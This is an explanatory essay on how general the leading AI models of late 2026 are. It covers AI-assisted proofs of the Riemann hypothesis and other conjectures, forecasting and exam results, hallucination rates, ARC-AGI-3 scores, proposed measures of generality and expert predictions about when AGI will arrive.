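Some of the doubt came from inside the industry. Dupoux and colleagues cite two OpenAI cofounders, Ilya Sutskever, who did much to persuade the company to scale up, and Andrej Karpathy, as suggesting that the returns from scaling were diminishing. The growth of reinforcement learning has since changed what "current approaches" means, so a researcher who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 could give the same answer today about very different methods.

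## How general are the strongest models of 2026?

The strongest models of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, and they forecast world events about as well as professionals. But they often guess when they do not know an answer, and they retain little of what they learn during use. Whether this counts as general intelligence depends partly on how one weighs these strengths against the weaknesses.

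### What the models learn from besides text

None of the leading models is strictly text-only. Developers also train them on images and, in some cases, sound and video. They then train the models further with rewards for generating successful answers and programs.

How much each source contributes to a model's ability is hard to measure, because the effect of one source depends on the others. Suppose a model would score 60 on some test after training on text alone, 10 after images alone and 80 after both. Images appear to add 20 points if the developer adds them last, but only 10 if they come first. The other 10 points come from the combination. The contribution of reward training is hard to separate for the same reason, since it relies on pretraining for the first correct answers. To measure these effects, a company would have to train a very large model several times with parts of the data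 left out, which is expensive and has little commercial use.

Most of the results below are still in text, since the proofs, the forecasts and most examination answers are written in words or code. So these results are much better evidence of how far learning from text can go when combined with other training than of what text can do alone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how accurately a formula estimates the number of primes below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula gives 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays below a limit that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the given number. At a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million.

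On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

Nobody could read all this in a day, but other people could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

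1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

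The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files, which also contain a proof of a generalized form of the hypothesis. Understanding the argument is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide he wrote with help from three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language. A much shorter Lean version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, followed within five days.

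### What people contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe." Claude suggested, among other things, chaining together operations called theta lifts, using √*X* of them for a sum of length *X*, or a thousand for a sum with a million terms. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

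The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a true AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. The proof also depends on the two million lines of Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had spent years writing.

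Marcus is right that Alpöge did far more than type in the question. But needing a collaborator is a strange reason to deny that a system is general. Human mathematicians also rely on colleagues and libraries, and hardly any mathematicians could have helped with this problem. It is harder to say how much Alpöge's skill mattered. Persiflage, a number theorist, thinks Alpöge is perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computation (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

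Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The conjecture implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic and OpenAI obtained different lower bounds, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Because two companies reached the same result, it is less likely that such proofs depend on one gifted user.

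### Hundreds of other theorems

OpenAI had already released 372 mathematical results on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method has long guaranteed at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

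The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she wrote that the paper was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". This counts against the idea that the models only recombine known techniques. Marcus had heard of no new concepts in the Riemann proof, but Alpöge's account describes several new ideas, and others will very likely find more once they have had time to study the proof.

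*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and that the model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three other results and repaired fourteen. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computation available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber.

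A success rate of 9% on previously unsolved problems is extraordinary, and the results covered most broad areas of mathematics, but none were outside it. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. It is stronger as a warning that the method may not work as well in other fields, because a computer can't check a business plan or a cancer treatment as it checks a proof. Tests outside mathematics are therefore better evidence of breadth.

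### Forecasts and examinations

The answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist yet when a model makes its forecast, so the model can't have memorized it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question in each round. A negative score means the professionals did better.

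| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to show which team is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Adding weaker bots to the bot team also lowered its score sharply, to −12.1 when all 274 were included, so the result reflects the best AI forecasters and not typical ones.

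In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Within a year he had changed his mind, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes them as close to top human performance. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, which is a reason for some caution, but Wilson's figures support the same conclusion. Forecasting draws on politics, economics and many other subjects, so it tests breadth better than any single branch of mathematics. But it also favours language models, because the evidence is mostly written and the answer is a probability.

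Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model got 8% right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined set of 1,000 questions.

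These scores measure expert knowledge across an unusually wide range of subjects. But each question has an agreed answer, as Watson's quiz clues did. Watson's success with those clues was a poor guide to how it would perform in a hospital. The newer models have already proved useful in many more fields than Watson did. Still, the exam can't test whether a system knows which question to ask or what to do when experts disagree.

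### Guessing

Watson estimated its confidence before it pressed the buzzer. Some of the best models of 2026 are surprisingly bad at this. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and calculates what it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

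The rate applies only to questions a model fails to answer correctly. If Astra and Argon each failed on 40 of 100 questions, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon one or two. A model could get a rate of zero by refusing to answer anything, so a low rate does not by itself indicate a better model.

The range from 4% to 59% among models of broadly the same design suggests that Goertzel's explanation, that language models make up facts because of their design, is incomplete. Training and the developer's choices evidently account for much of the problem. Whatever the cause, a model that invents an answer more than half the time when it lacks the correct one needs constant checking by anyone who relies on it, however good the rest of its work is.

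### Puzzles without instructions

Interactive puzzles looked like a clear weakness until the middle of 2026. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

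GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at first, although it had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model got past the first of six levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the official test software, which did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed it as it grew long, the model tripled its overall score and solved all six levels of that game.

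The organization that runs the test then tried both arrangements with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. In the other, the software also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of running the test:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
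|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Running Astra at higher effort cost less in both columns because it needed fewer moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces. In these small worlds, a language model can apparently build a model of its surroundings and use it to plan, which LeCun says such models can't do. Astra did this largely with symbols, which Marcus has long said AI needs.

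*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with its reasoning preserved. Much smaller systems have also done well. The winner of the accompanying competition, in which programs had to run without internet access, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public version in nine hours, using an open language model and one graphics card.

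Interactive puzzles of this type are therefore no longer a good example of what language models cannot do. But the games are deliberately simple. They have few rules and require no knowledge of the world. Success at them is also not the same as AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

### Learning after release

Frieder's system learned during the test only by taking notes, and its weights were not trained on the test games. It tried short sequences of moves, then saved to files the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. The files remained available when the model's input filled up and it had to start afresh.

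This partly answers Sutton's complaint about fixed weights, since notes are evidently enough to learn the rules of a small game in a few hours. Skills that are hard to put into words remain a problem. A doctor who has seen 10,000 rashes would have trouble writing down everything she has learned from them, and a model that had to reread the notes before each patient would use a lot of computation.

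The difference between 62.7% and 98.6% on the same games also shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. But nobody has shown that better software can let a model work for years in a changing job, so continual learning remains the most serious gap the critics identified.

### Scoring generality from 0 to 100%

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the gap in memory part of the score. It starts from a theory that psychologists developed by studying which human abilities tend to go together. From this it takes ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and tests each with a set of narrower tasks. The paper scored two OpenAI models:

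| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. This ceiling is reasonable for a test of whether AI matches an educated adult, but it means the total score doesn't reflect the most striking progress of 2026. The newer models would presumably do better on reasoning. Their score for storing memories would depend on whether the tester counts notes and files kept outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and searchable files as workarounds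 for missing memory.

The total also depends on giving each ability the same weight. GPT-5 got 57 of the 90 points available outside long-term storage, or about 63%, and none of the 10 points for storage. With the same test results, its total would fall from 57% to about 32% if storage counted for half instead of a tenth, and to zero if the ten scores were multiplied instead of added.

### The argument against a single scale

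The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think no choice of weights can solve this problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weigh them. One formula may give a system a score of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible will give a very different score. They think using people as the standard does not help much, because human ability is uneven too. People learn language easily but are slow at arithmetic and can keep few things in mind at once.

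They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description well, since it solved an open problem in mathematics but got stuck in a simple puzzle game. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system lacks great general ability, and that an excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not establish ability elsewhere.

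Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is convincing against precise totals, but it doesn't rule out all comparisons. They accept that a person is more general than a chess program on any reasonable weighting of tasks. If a future system did better than people at every task, the weights would not matter. They matter now because people and the best models each do better at some tasks, so someone who needs theorems proved and someone who needs a nurse can reasonably rank the same model very differently.

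Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, share some of these doubts but still want to measure generality. They would average a model's performance over a range of tasks instead of asking whether it is intelligent. If *f*(*t*) is a model's score on task *t*, the model's generality is the expected value of *f*(*t*) when *t* is drawn at random from a distribution *Q*. This requires no theory of intelligence, but *Q* sets the weight of each task, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies here too.

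Dhar and colleagues also point out that models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. Two models may each solve half the tasks, with one failing the hardest half and the other failing at random. They therefore propose a second measure, 1/*S*, where *S* is how widely a model's successes spread along a scale of difficulty. But under their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores only about 0.43. The measure therefore makes sense only for models of similar overall ability.

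### Is AGI already here?

In 2007 Norvig expected no great discovery soon, but in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that AGI had already arrived. They listed five ways in which language models were general: the models could discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, handle images and sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and learn new tasks from instructions or examples. Norvig and Agüera y Arcas considered the last the most important, because it let a model do things its designers had never thought of.

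They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. On this view, later improvements in performance do not change when generality began. They also distinguished two kinds of criticism. One is that a system must contain certain parts, such as logical symbols, to count as intelligent, which they rejected because a good test should be enough. The other is a prediction that a system without those parts will fail, which the test will settle.

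Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), accusing them of lowering the bar. Models at the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, though their training text presumably explained both. Marcus and Davis also argued that a new use for an old mechanism does not make it intelligent. Graphics chips, for example, turned out to be good for training neural networks, but nobody calls the chips AGI. They added that nobody could know that the most important parts of AGI were in place until somebody had built it.

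The last objection still holds. Most of the examples of failure are out of date, and so is the claim that language models are weak at planning, at least for the games in ARC-AGI-3. These criticisms were predictions by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own standard, and many of them turned out to be wrong. The complaint about reliability has held up better, given the hallucination rates.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "general". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant breadth, while Marcus and Davis also required dependable performance. The models of 2023 were broad but not dependable. The models of 2026 are much closer to Marcus and Davis's standard on written work, but still fall short of it.

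### How soon do people expect AGI?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of people, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" it. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The missing abilities he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also thought coming up with an important conjecture would be much harder than proving one.

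By October he expected AGI within two to three years. The Free Press Journal quoted him in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Reasoning and planning had clearly improved in the meantime, and the notes in ARC-AGI-3 are a form of learning from a few examples, but continual learning had changed less.

Hassabis has proposed testing the creative part of his definition by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model could therefore check a new theory of gravity against this anomaly, but it would first have to recognize that a new theory was needed.

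A success would be very hard to dismiss if no later text had slipped into the training data, but even one modern preface in a digitized book could give away the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than companies use now, so the model might have had too little to learn from. Nearly every human would also fail the test. It suits Hassabis's definition, but most other definitions require far less.

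The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed the work. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

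Recent experience is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, and as late as July it had been in the 2040s. But a proof needs only thought and computation, while an expert in medicine or engineering may have to wait months to learn whether an idea works. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. That estimate is a good reason to expect faster progress in software, where results come back within hours or days, but it is weaker support for a forecast about virtually all tasks.
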